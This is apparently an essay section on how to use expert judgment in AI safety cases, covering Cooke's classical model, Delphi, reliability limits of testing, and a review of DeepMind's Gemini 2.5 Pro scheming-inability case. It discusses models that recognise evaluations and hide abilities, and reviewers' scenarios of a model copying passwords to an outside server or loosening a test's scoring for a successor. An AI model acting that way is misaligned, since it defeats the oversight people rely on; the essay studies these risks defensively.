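SSHAC tests experts' arguments, but a persuasive expert can still be wrong. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed since the late 1980s, tests experts on some questions whose answers can be checked and gives more weight to those who do well.

Seed questions come from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst either knows them or will find out later. For example, a developer might ask cybersecurity specialists to predict the results of hacking tests that it has run but not published. The experts also answer the study's main questions, which usually have no answer that anyone can look up.

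For each question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being at or below the first number, a 50% chance for the second and a 95% chance for the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions.

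**Calibration.** Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures how far the actual proportions are from the expected ones:

r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true answers in bin i, and sᵢ is the actual share. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the four bins for expert A, and 2, 3, 3 and 2 for expert B.

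| Bin | Expected share | A's share | A: s ln(s/p) | B's share | B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06931 | 0.2 | 0.27726 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.04711 | 0.3 | −0.12164 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05268 | 0.3 | −0.12164 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27726 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.07488 | 1 | 0.31124 |

An empty bin adds zero. Multiplying each sum by 2 × 10 gives r = 1.498 for A and r = 6.225 for B.

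The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large by chance. A higher score is better. With four bins, the analyst calculates the score from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This is an approximation when there are only ten questions. The score is about 0.68 for A and about 0.10 for B.

B's ranges were too narrow. Each was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true answer, so about one in ten should have missed, but four did. But B's score of 0.10 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about one time in ten. Scores fall quickly as misses increase. With six misses, and the answers split 3, 2, 2 and 3, the score would have been about 0.002. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions are enough to identify only gross differences between experts, but says that differences within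 panels are usually large.

**Information.** An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, which would be useless. The second score therefore rewards narrower ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if known, and extends it a little at both ends, typically by 10%. The analyst then compares the expert's probabilities with an even spread over that interval:

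I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the share of the interval that lies in bin i. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. A's quantiles are 10, 30 and 50, so the bins take up 10%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the interval, and the information score is 0.58. B's quantiles are 20, 30 and 40, a range half as wide, and the score is twice as high, at 1.16. The analyst averages these scores over the questions, and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude.

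**Weights.** Each expert's weight is calibration times information, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, α:

w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. If A's average information score is 0.58 and B's is 1.16, A gets 0.68 × 0.58 = 0.39 and B gets 0.10 × 1.16 = 0.12, so A ends up with about 77% of the weight. By design, B's narrower ranges don't make up for the poorer calibration. In a typical panel, information scores differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

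The study's result is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. A cut-off of 0.05 would keep both experts, but one of 0.2 would exclude B. Analysts can use a conventional value, such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cut-off low enough to include every expert. They can also choose the value that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it experts can maximize their expected long-run score only by stating what they really believe.

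### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

There is good evidence that experts need testing. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and early 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, Cooke's preferred term for well calibrated. Organizations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency had paid the experts in these studies for their expertise.

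It is less clear that weighting experts by their scores is better than weighting them equally. In 2008, Cooke and Goossens published data from 45 earlier studies, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. They found that performance weights did better, but they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights scored higher on the combined score, which is calibration times information, in 32 of the 33 newer studies. Cooke found the same in 53 of 58. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since the weights have already been fitted to the answers.

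Ideally, researchers would test the weights against the answers to the real questions, but those answers rarely become available. Instead, they use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Robert Clemen, who tried this first, left out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the test with more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28, but not when they expanded it to 40.

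Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one, the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, and the method gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head causes the same problem in reverse, so the method looks worse on every toss than it really is.

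The objection is sound, but the example also shows how much can depend on a single question. Colson and Cooke say that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Anyone using ten seed questions should probably check whether the conclusion holds when each one is removed in turn.

Eggstaff and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every possible way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies, and found that performance weights did significantly better. Colson and Cooke applied the same technique to their 33 studies. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about one in a thousand.

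But performance weights did worse on calibration alone. When 80% of the questions were used for training, their average calibration score was only 75% of the score for equal weights. They still scored higher overall because they were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider this loss of calibration small compared with the differences between experts, and for many purposes it's worth accepting to get a much narrower range. A safety regulator might reasonably prefer the wider range from equal weights, since the worst mistake is to rule out a disaster that then happens.

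Some individual studies also failed in ways the averages don't show. In a study about San Diego, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many questions the researchers used to set them. Performance weighting can favor the better experts in a panel, but it can't help much if every expert is poor. In a study that Cooke lists under Spain, five experts answered ten seed questions so badly that the calibration score was about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights.

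Cooke has also tested whether the differences between experts are real or due to luck. For each of the 58 studies, a computer shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones, and overall they clearly did not. But luck might still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies, depending on the measure. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the evidence for it, so more independent tests would be welcome. Still, the case for scoring experts is already strong, and an organizer who distrusts the weights can publish the scores without using them.

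Organizers should not average the experts' quantiles, whichever weights they use. Suppose one expert is nearly sure a value is between 0 and 10, and another is nearly sure it is between 90 and 100. Averaging their low and high figures gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider practically impossible. Averaging their probability distributions instead preserves the disagreement. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies, and in 18 of them the averaged quantiles were so overconfident that a standard statistical test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level.

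The classical model also assumes that skill at answering the seed questions carries over to the real question. The scores can't establish this, and it becomes doubtful when the seed questions are very different from the real one, as they would be for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Delphi-style methods

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and usually anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts can then revise their own answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

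Delphi is cheaper than a series of workshops, and its anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Like SSHAC, Delphi lets experts learn from one another, but without having to defend their views in person. The classical model keeps the experts' estimates as given and adjusts only the weight each expert receives.

The main difficulty with Delphi is interpreting agreement. Experts' estimates may converge because someone made a good argument, or because the experts don't want to stand apart from the group. If they share a mistaken assumption, another round may make them more confident without making them more accurate. An organizer can reduce this problem by keeping the first-round answers, asking for a reason with every change, and adding seed questions to score the final answers.

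### What an auditor can read afterwards

Each method produces a different record, so an auditor can check different things.

| Method | What the auditor can read | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Expert elicitation under NUREG-1563 | Each expert's name, answers, reasons and revisions; how the organizers combined the answers; the effect of dissenting views | How accurate these experts usually are |
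| SSHAC | The data and models considered; the reasons for including, excluding and weighting each model; the reviewers' comments and closure letter | Whether the range contains the truth |
| Classical model | The seed questions and true answers; each expert's quantiles, scores and weight; the cut-off; the experts' reasons | Whether skill at the seed questions carries over to the real one |
| Delphi | The questions, answers and summaries from each round, and any reasons the coordinator collected | Whether experts changed their minds because of evidence or social pressure |

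An auditor can recalculate the classical model's weights from the raw answers and see whether a different cut-off would have changed the conclusion. A SSHAC report should contain enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the hazard calculation, but the auditor has to read the team's reasons to judge the weights used in it. The NRC suggests asking whether the team overlooked any relevant data or models, gave good reasons for its weights, and left unresolved any reviewer comments that could significantly affect the results. It also strongly recommends that regulators attend the workshops, because some details of the process and the science may be hard to understand from the documents alone.

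## Five tests for relying on judgment

A careful procedure for collecting expert judgment doesn't settle whether the question should go to experts at all. Experts may have had no way to learn the answer, or an experiment might find it more reliably. No regulator applies the following five tests as a set. They are a synthesis of aviation and nuclear practice with research on how accurate experts are and how much testing can prove. A safety argument has better grounds for relying on a judgment the more of these statements are true:

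1. The judges have a track record on similar cases with known outcomes.
2. No feasible test would answer the question.
3. The conclusion survives if the judgment is wrong by a stated margin.
4. The thing judged cannot shape the evidence.
5. An error would show itself before serious harm.

### A track record on similar cases

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman studied professionals who felt sure and were wrong, as he had been when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He still felt that he could tell how each candidate would do even after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Klein and Kahneman expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009)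 concludes that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units have both, and some can recognize a life-threatening infection before the blood tests come back positive. Long-term political forecasters don't have both, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that people develop expertise in decision making only under particular conditions.

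An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even if it is poor, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them too sure. A developer with ten benchmarks that all measure nearly the same skill could easily become overconfident in this way.

A good record may also cover only part of someone's job. Weather forecasters predict rain and temperature better than hail. Similarly, a specialist who is excellent at finding software flaws may have no record of predicting what a novice could do with a model's help.

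In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a trial that shows how experts can misjudge something in their own daily work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their code well, but they had never seen how much difference AI made, because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

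The 19% is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned for a second trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, which distorted the sample. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. A track record also goes out of date quickly in this field, since someone who judged early 2025 models correctly could be wrong about 2026 models.

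AI safety researchers get even less feedback, because nobody ever learns the right answer to many of their questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by a model. In their first scores, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If one proposal in each pair really was better and the researchers made their mistakes independently, 53% agreement would mean that each picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, the true figure would be lower.

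The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Discussion alone did not increase their agreement with colleagues outside the discussion, which was 49%. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence afterward. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher also saw a large gap in quality, and they estimate agreement on these at 77%. In 17% of cases, researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, which was easy to fix. But 23% of the disagreement came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and those are hard to resolve without known outcomes.

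AI models do not yet solve the problem. The best one that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences in 60% of 92 comparisons. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, and all the other frontier models they tested scored within that range.

Models do much better when experiments give them a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks of this kind. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best expert attempts using less than half as much computing for its experiments. TASTE, by contrast, measures only agreement, and ten researchers could agree on a wrong answer.

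Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so requiring a track record may disqualify everyone on the questions that matter most. A safety case should admit this instead of citing experience in a neighboring field. But a developer can often split off parts of the question that have answers and use them as seed questions. If the specialists do badly on those, there is little reason to trust them on the rest.

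### No feasible test would answer the question

When a test can settle a question, it should usually be preferred to expert judgment, even if the experts have a good record. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by clinicians and other professionals with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only some of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Lewis Goldberg later built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses, and the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the fact that people often judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula gives the same answer each time.

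Training doesn't remove the temptation to skip a calculation. In Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two textbook authors, had to say how many subjects an experiment needed. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer.

Nuclear and aviation regulators already refuse to accept judgment in place of data or analysis that an applicant could reasonably provide. People can disagree about what is reasonable, because a developer with a launch date has a motive to find tests infeasible and a critic can always think of one more test. A fair compromise is for the developer to name the most informative test it did not run, and to state how much time and money it would have taken and which result would have changed the decision. If the claim is that a model can't help someone kill thousands of people, it would be hard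 to defend skipping a test that takes a week.

Feasibility can also change. METR could run a randomized trial in 2025, but a year later many developers would not give up AI to take part in one. By May 2026 METR was also surveying people about their productivity. It calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It says respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions, but some subjects would be intractable without surveys. Asking people is a legitimate use of judgment when there is no better method, but the lack of one doesn't make their answers more accurate.

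More questions will probably end up in this position. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers may therefore rely more on experts just as the experts' experience with older models becomes less useful.

### A margin for error, and the limit of what testing can show

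Experts will sometimes be wrong, so a safety argument should state how wrong they could be before its conclusion fails. Suppose experts put the chance of a successful attack at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the developer's limit is 1 in 1,000. The conclusion would hold even if the true chance were ten times higher than they estimated. Aviation manufacturers have to do something similar with critical assumptions they cannot validate.

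Testing cannot provide such a margin for claims of extreme safety. To show why, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what an observer can conclude from software that has run for some time without failing.

Assume that failures happen at random, at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through t hours without a failure is then:

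P(no failure in t hours, given λ) = e^(−λt)

An observer with no idea of the rate might treat every value of λ as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns this into a new distribution that favors low rates:

p(λ, given t₀ hours without failure) = t₀ e^(−λt₀)

To predict the next t hours, the observer averages the first formula over this distribution:

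P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of surviving another thousand. The chance falls to 9% for another 10,000 hours and 0.1% for another million.

Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer's expected rate is 1 in 1,000 per hour, and the probability that the true rate is as low as claimed is about one in a million. The software would have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years for a single copy, to bring the expected rate down to one in a billion. The observer would need three times as long to be 95% sure of the claim.

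The uniform prior is unfair to the software, because it treats a rate of a thousand failures an hour as no less plausible than a tiny one. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who starts out with some confidence in the engineers. They describe that confidence with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly like having already seen a failures in b hours:

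P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

They then ask what an observer must have believed before a thousand-hour test to conclude afterward that the software had an even chance of running a million hours without failure. One answer is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but an observer with those beliefs would have put the chance at 45.8% before the test. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance was already 49.9%. The test added about four percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second. Almost all the final confidence came from the observer's prior beliefs, and the test could not show whether it was justified.

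A good record with earlier products doesn't close the gap either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view of it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a company whose last ten models all proved safe, there would be a 1 in 12 chance of the next one being unsafe. Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new model is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a good record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically.

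Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

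AI models have one advantage over the software of 1993, which is that they can accumulate hours of use much faster. If 100 million people each use a chatbot for an hour a day, it reaches a billion hours in ten days, which could provide strong evidence about common kinds of failure. But those hours come after the release decision, and hardly any involve someone attacking a power grid. Each new version also weakens the earlier evidence, because a change that fixes one fault may introduce another.

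A regulator can respond by capping how much credit any argument gets. British nuclear guidelines from 1991 barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further safety the plant needed had to come from a separate mechanism.

Long arguments leave little room for error. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which must hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If experts are only 80% likely to be right about one part, confidence in the whole falls to about 77%. Several independent arguments for the same claim could reduce this problem.

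Choosing the margin is itself a judgment, but a reader who distrusts a factor of ten can try a factor of a hundred. Readers can do little with a statement that the team is confident. Margins work best for quantities, and whether a list of attack routes is complete isn't a quantity. The nearest equivalent in that case is to assume that one route is missing and ask whether the other protections would still hold.

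### Evidence that the model can't shape

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. It runs a test that detects the ability nine times out of ten when it is there and never raises a false alarm. The test finds nothing, so the chance falls to about 1.1%. If the model recognizes the test and hides the ability half the time, the chance falls only to 5.8%. If the model always hides the ability, a dangerous model and a harmless one produce the same result, so the chance stays at 10% however many times the developer repeats the test. An expert can't tell the two apart from those results either.

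OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It says readers should interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI also tracks cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded.

Human experts have trouble with the same kind of evidence. Kahneman and Klein report that auditors who are good at checking figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One likely reason is that people who commit fraud try to hide it.

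Judges can also distort the evidence. An early 20th-century physician seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm his hunch, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease and making his predictions look accurate. A developer could fool itself in a milder way by adjusting a model until it passes a test and then counting the pass as evidence.

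To apply this test, the developer should ask how much the model could have changed each piece of evidence. A model can choose how to answer a question, but it had no influence on how engineers built the electricity grid. A stricter test that excluded all evidence the model could influence would rule out any judgment about how a capable model behaves, since such a model could influence almost everything its testers see. It would also stop companies from hiring anyone, because job candidates shape their interviews. Employers deal with this by speaking to former colleagues and starting people on probation, which gives them evidence the candidate has less control over. The developer may reply that the model is too weak to deceive anyone, but this is itself a claim about the model's ability, and it becomes harder to support with each generation.

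### Errors that show themselves early

A mistaken judgment is much less dangerous if someone will notice the mistake in time. Engineers have long relied on this by changing designs gradually. Littlewood and Strigini describe how small improvements, each used long enough to build a convincing record before the next, could in principle turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. This approach works less well for complex software, where after many fixes the next one may be as likely to do harm as good.

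A long period without failures can also be misleading, because the first visible sign of an error may be the failure people were trying to prevent. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on January 15, 1990.

Someone also has to pass the warning on. Boeing's 2012 simulator test exposed the mistaken assumption about 737 MAX pilots years before the crashes, but apparently nobody told the FAA. So a developer that relies on early warning should say what the warning sign would be, who would see it, and whether that person could act in time.

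Suppose experts judge that a new model gives little help to scammers. The developer can release it to a limited group and watch for abuse. If the experts were wrong, the developer can restrict the model before it does much damage. This plan fails if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), since nobody can recall every copy. It also fails for risks where the first sign of a mistake would be an epidemic, because restricting the model then would be too late to prevent the harm.

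There is also a moral objection to relying on early warning when the warning sign is harm to the first few victims, because the developer is using those people to detect the problem, usually without asking them. It seems reasonable to count early warning in a safety case's favor only when it would come from tests, near misses, or harms that the developer can repair.

### Must a claim pass all five?

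Few judgments would pass all five tests. A nurse's suspicion that a newborn has an infection comes close. She has seen many sick infants, and the baby isn't trying to mislead her. If she is wrong, the baby usually just gets some unnecessary antibiotics, and a blood test soon reveals the mistake. She has good reason to act before the result arrives because the blood test is slow. An expert's judgment that a frontier model has no hidden aims might fail every test.

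The developer should always run the feasible tests, because skipping them saves only time and money. After that, strength in one respect can partly make up for weakness in another. Experts with no track record may be acceptable if they could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion. A thin margin may be acceptable if an error would appear quickly and the developer could reverse the decision. The more serious the possible harm, the fewer weaknesses a regulator should accept, just as the FAA asks for more analysis of a catastrophic failure than of a minor one.

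A model's ability to shape the evidence is harder to compensate for, because it undermines other protections too. A model that can fool its testers might also fool the people who monitor it after release, so they might never get the early warning. The experts' record would include only the deceptions that somebody caught. The developer's safest course is then to assume that the model has the ability in question and check whether the other protections are sufficient.

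### Would strict tests block every new technology?

The Airbus A320 is a good example for anyone who holds this view. It entered service in 1988 and relied on flight-critical software more than any earlier airliner had. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified it, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Design for validation* argues that many signs indicated the step was premature. Yet the A320 became one of the world's most widely used airliners and has a good safety record. A regulator that insisted on proof would have kept a safe aircraft out of service.

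But that record took decades to build and didn't exist in 1988. The regulators may have judged well or been lucky, and we can't tell which from one aircraft. Software certification still relies largely on methods other than proof. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

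Approval may still be possible when a safety argument fails the tests. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that less depends on the software. An AI developer could do this by giving a model fewer permissions, or by requiring a person to approve its most dangerous actions. The developer could also make a weaker claim that its evidence supports.

A new technology may be worth using even if its safety is uncertain, because the alternative has risks too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger. They ask only that decision-makers weigh the costs and benefits using the modest reliability that has actually been demonstrated. On that approach, a government could approve an AI model that fails several of the tests, as long as it says it is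 accepting a risk and doesn't claim that experts have shown the model to be safe.

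## Judging how harm could happen and how much risk is acceptable

The developer in the blackout example starts by claiming that an attacker would have to find and exploit unknown security flaws. One counterexample would refute this, such as a grid operator whose control system still has its factory password. But failing to find a counterexample wouldn't prove the claim, because the next search might succeed.

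Judging how harm could happen is easier in the nuclear and aerospace industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers there can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. A reactor has a known set of pumps and valves, while people use a general-purpose AI model for many different tasks, in settings its developer may never see. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions a catalog of 1,725 documented AI risks, collected from 74 earlier frameworks. Many entries overlap, and even a list this long may be incomplete.

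### Better and worse lists

Some lists still deserve more trust than others. One way to tell is to have two teams make lists separately and compare them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same arithmetic works for lists:

estimated total = (routes on list A × routes on list B) ÷ routes on both

If one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are probably missing.

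The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every route is equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Teams that have read the same papers will find and miss the same routes, which makes the estimate too low, so it is best read as a minimum. It also helps to choose people with different backgrounds. For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends adding specialists in biological weapons and people who work in biodefense to the usual biosecurity experts.

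A single team can get some of the same benefit by searching for routes to harm in two directions. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which assessors work forward from what a model can do and backward from the harm. If only one search finds a route, the team should ask why the other missed it.

Incident records are useful because they show that a route to harm is plausible. Cybersecurity has decades of these records, but they are incomplete because attackers publish little about their failures and companies can only report the attacks they noticed. Sophisticated modern biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no record to consult, so experts have to reason about events that have never occurred.

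A list of scenarios drawn up for another purpose can also mislead. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the nonprofit SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method, then narrowed the combinations to nine scenarios. They favored attacks that had been common in the past and dropped ones they considered unrealistic, such as an amateur hacker attacking critical infrastructure. That attack is nearly the same as the one in the blackout example. Their method was a sensible way to choose representative scenarios, but a developer who used the nine as a complete list would miss the attack it needed to consider.

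### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument has two halves:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
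- According to tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If harm requires both abilities, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one. But the argument then depends on whether harm really does require both. If there is a route to severe harm that needs neither ability, the model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

Few developers have published anything as explicit as DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises DeepMind for avoiding the much harder task of proving that the model's aims were good, laying out its reasoning clearly enough for outsiders to attack, and releasing its tests. The review also praises DeepMind for listing objections to its own case, for example that a model might act too fast for people to follow, or that a company might save money by supervising AI less closely than staff.

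DeepMind gave the label "expert consensus" to the premise that a model would need situational awareness, and cited two works in support. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and use it. The reviewers accept that this supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but Cotra doesn't say how much. The second work, a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how its developers reward it, but DeepMind left these out.

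Two works would be weak evidence of a consensus even if they agreed completely. DeepMind could have asked a panel of specialists and published each answer, as American nuclear guidance recommends. DeepMind would then have known whether any of them disagreed, and why.

The premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm carries the label "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no worked examples supporting it. DeepMind had reasoned that companies have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

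That comparison depends on three further assumptions: that oversight of employees has prevented severe harm, that companies will watch AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles a human employee in the ways that matter. DeepMind's own list of objections casts doubt on the last two. The reviewers tested the first assumption against the historical record.

Their main counterexamples are the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and an error at the trading firm Knight Capital. They say the outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, Knight installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the right access made a change, the usual checks failed to stop it, and nobody needed to hide anything.

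These examples are good but not equally strong. Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents. The reviewers mention a third case only in passing, though it may be their best. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, concealed huge unauthorized bets. He got away with it for so long partly because the bank failed to follow up dozens of internal alerts, which suggests that an ordinary employee can do severe damage without unusual stealth.

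The reviewers also devised their own scenarios for how harm could happen. In one, a safety researcher tests a model in what should be an isolated environment but gives it a privileged account and an open internet connection. The model copies passwords to an outside server and continues from there. It doesn't have to evade oversight or work out where it is, because the researcher has already given it the access it needs. In another, a model that helps write safety software slightly loosens the scoring of a test, and a more capable successor passes that test months later. Reviewers might miss the change simply because the model writes so much code.

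The reviewers considered the misconfigured test moderately plausible and the loosened scoring somewhat less so. Those ratings are themselves the judgments of a small team, without probabilities or a track record. But even an unlikely route would undermine DeepMind's premise that no such route exists.

Mary Phuong, who co-wrote the safety case, clarified its main claim before the review began. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review doesn't include a reply. It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it decided to use the model or meant it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a real decision, which would be rather harsh if it was only research.

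A developer could make the premise easier to defend by claiming less. It could say that it searched for routes to a stated scale of harm without ability X and found none, and list each search and who did it. This claim would still depend on judgment, but a reader could see where nobody had looked.

### What numerical estimates can support

Once a developer has a list of routes to harm, it can ask experts how likely each one is. SaferAI has tried to connect these estimates to test results, so that a better benchmark score would raise the estimated risk.

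Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour pilot with experts on one step of an attack, in which criminals develop malware and install it at a large company. They told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI. They then described five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked how that success rate would change if each puzzle were the hardest the criminals' AI model could solve. For each puzzle, the experts gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it.

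The organizers invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered throughout. They excluded two of those for misunderstanding the question. The remaining five gave these final answers for the hardest puzzle:

| Group | Estimated chance of success | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 75% | Many criminals have limited skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot |
| B | 38%, 38% | Puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware work is messy |

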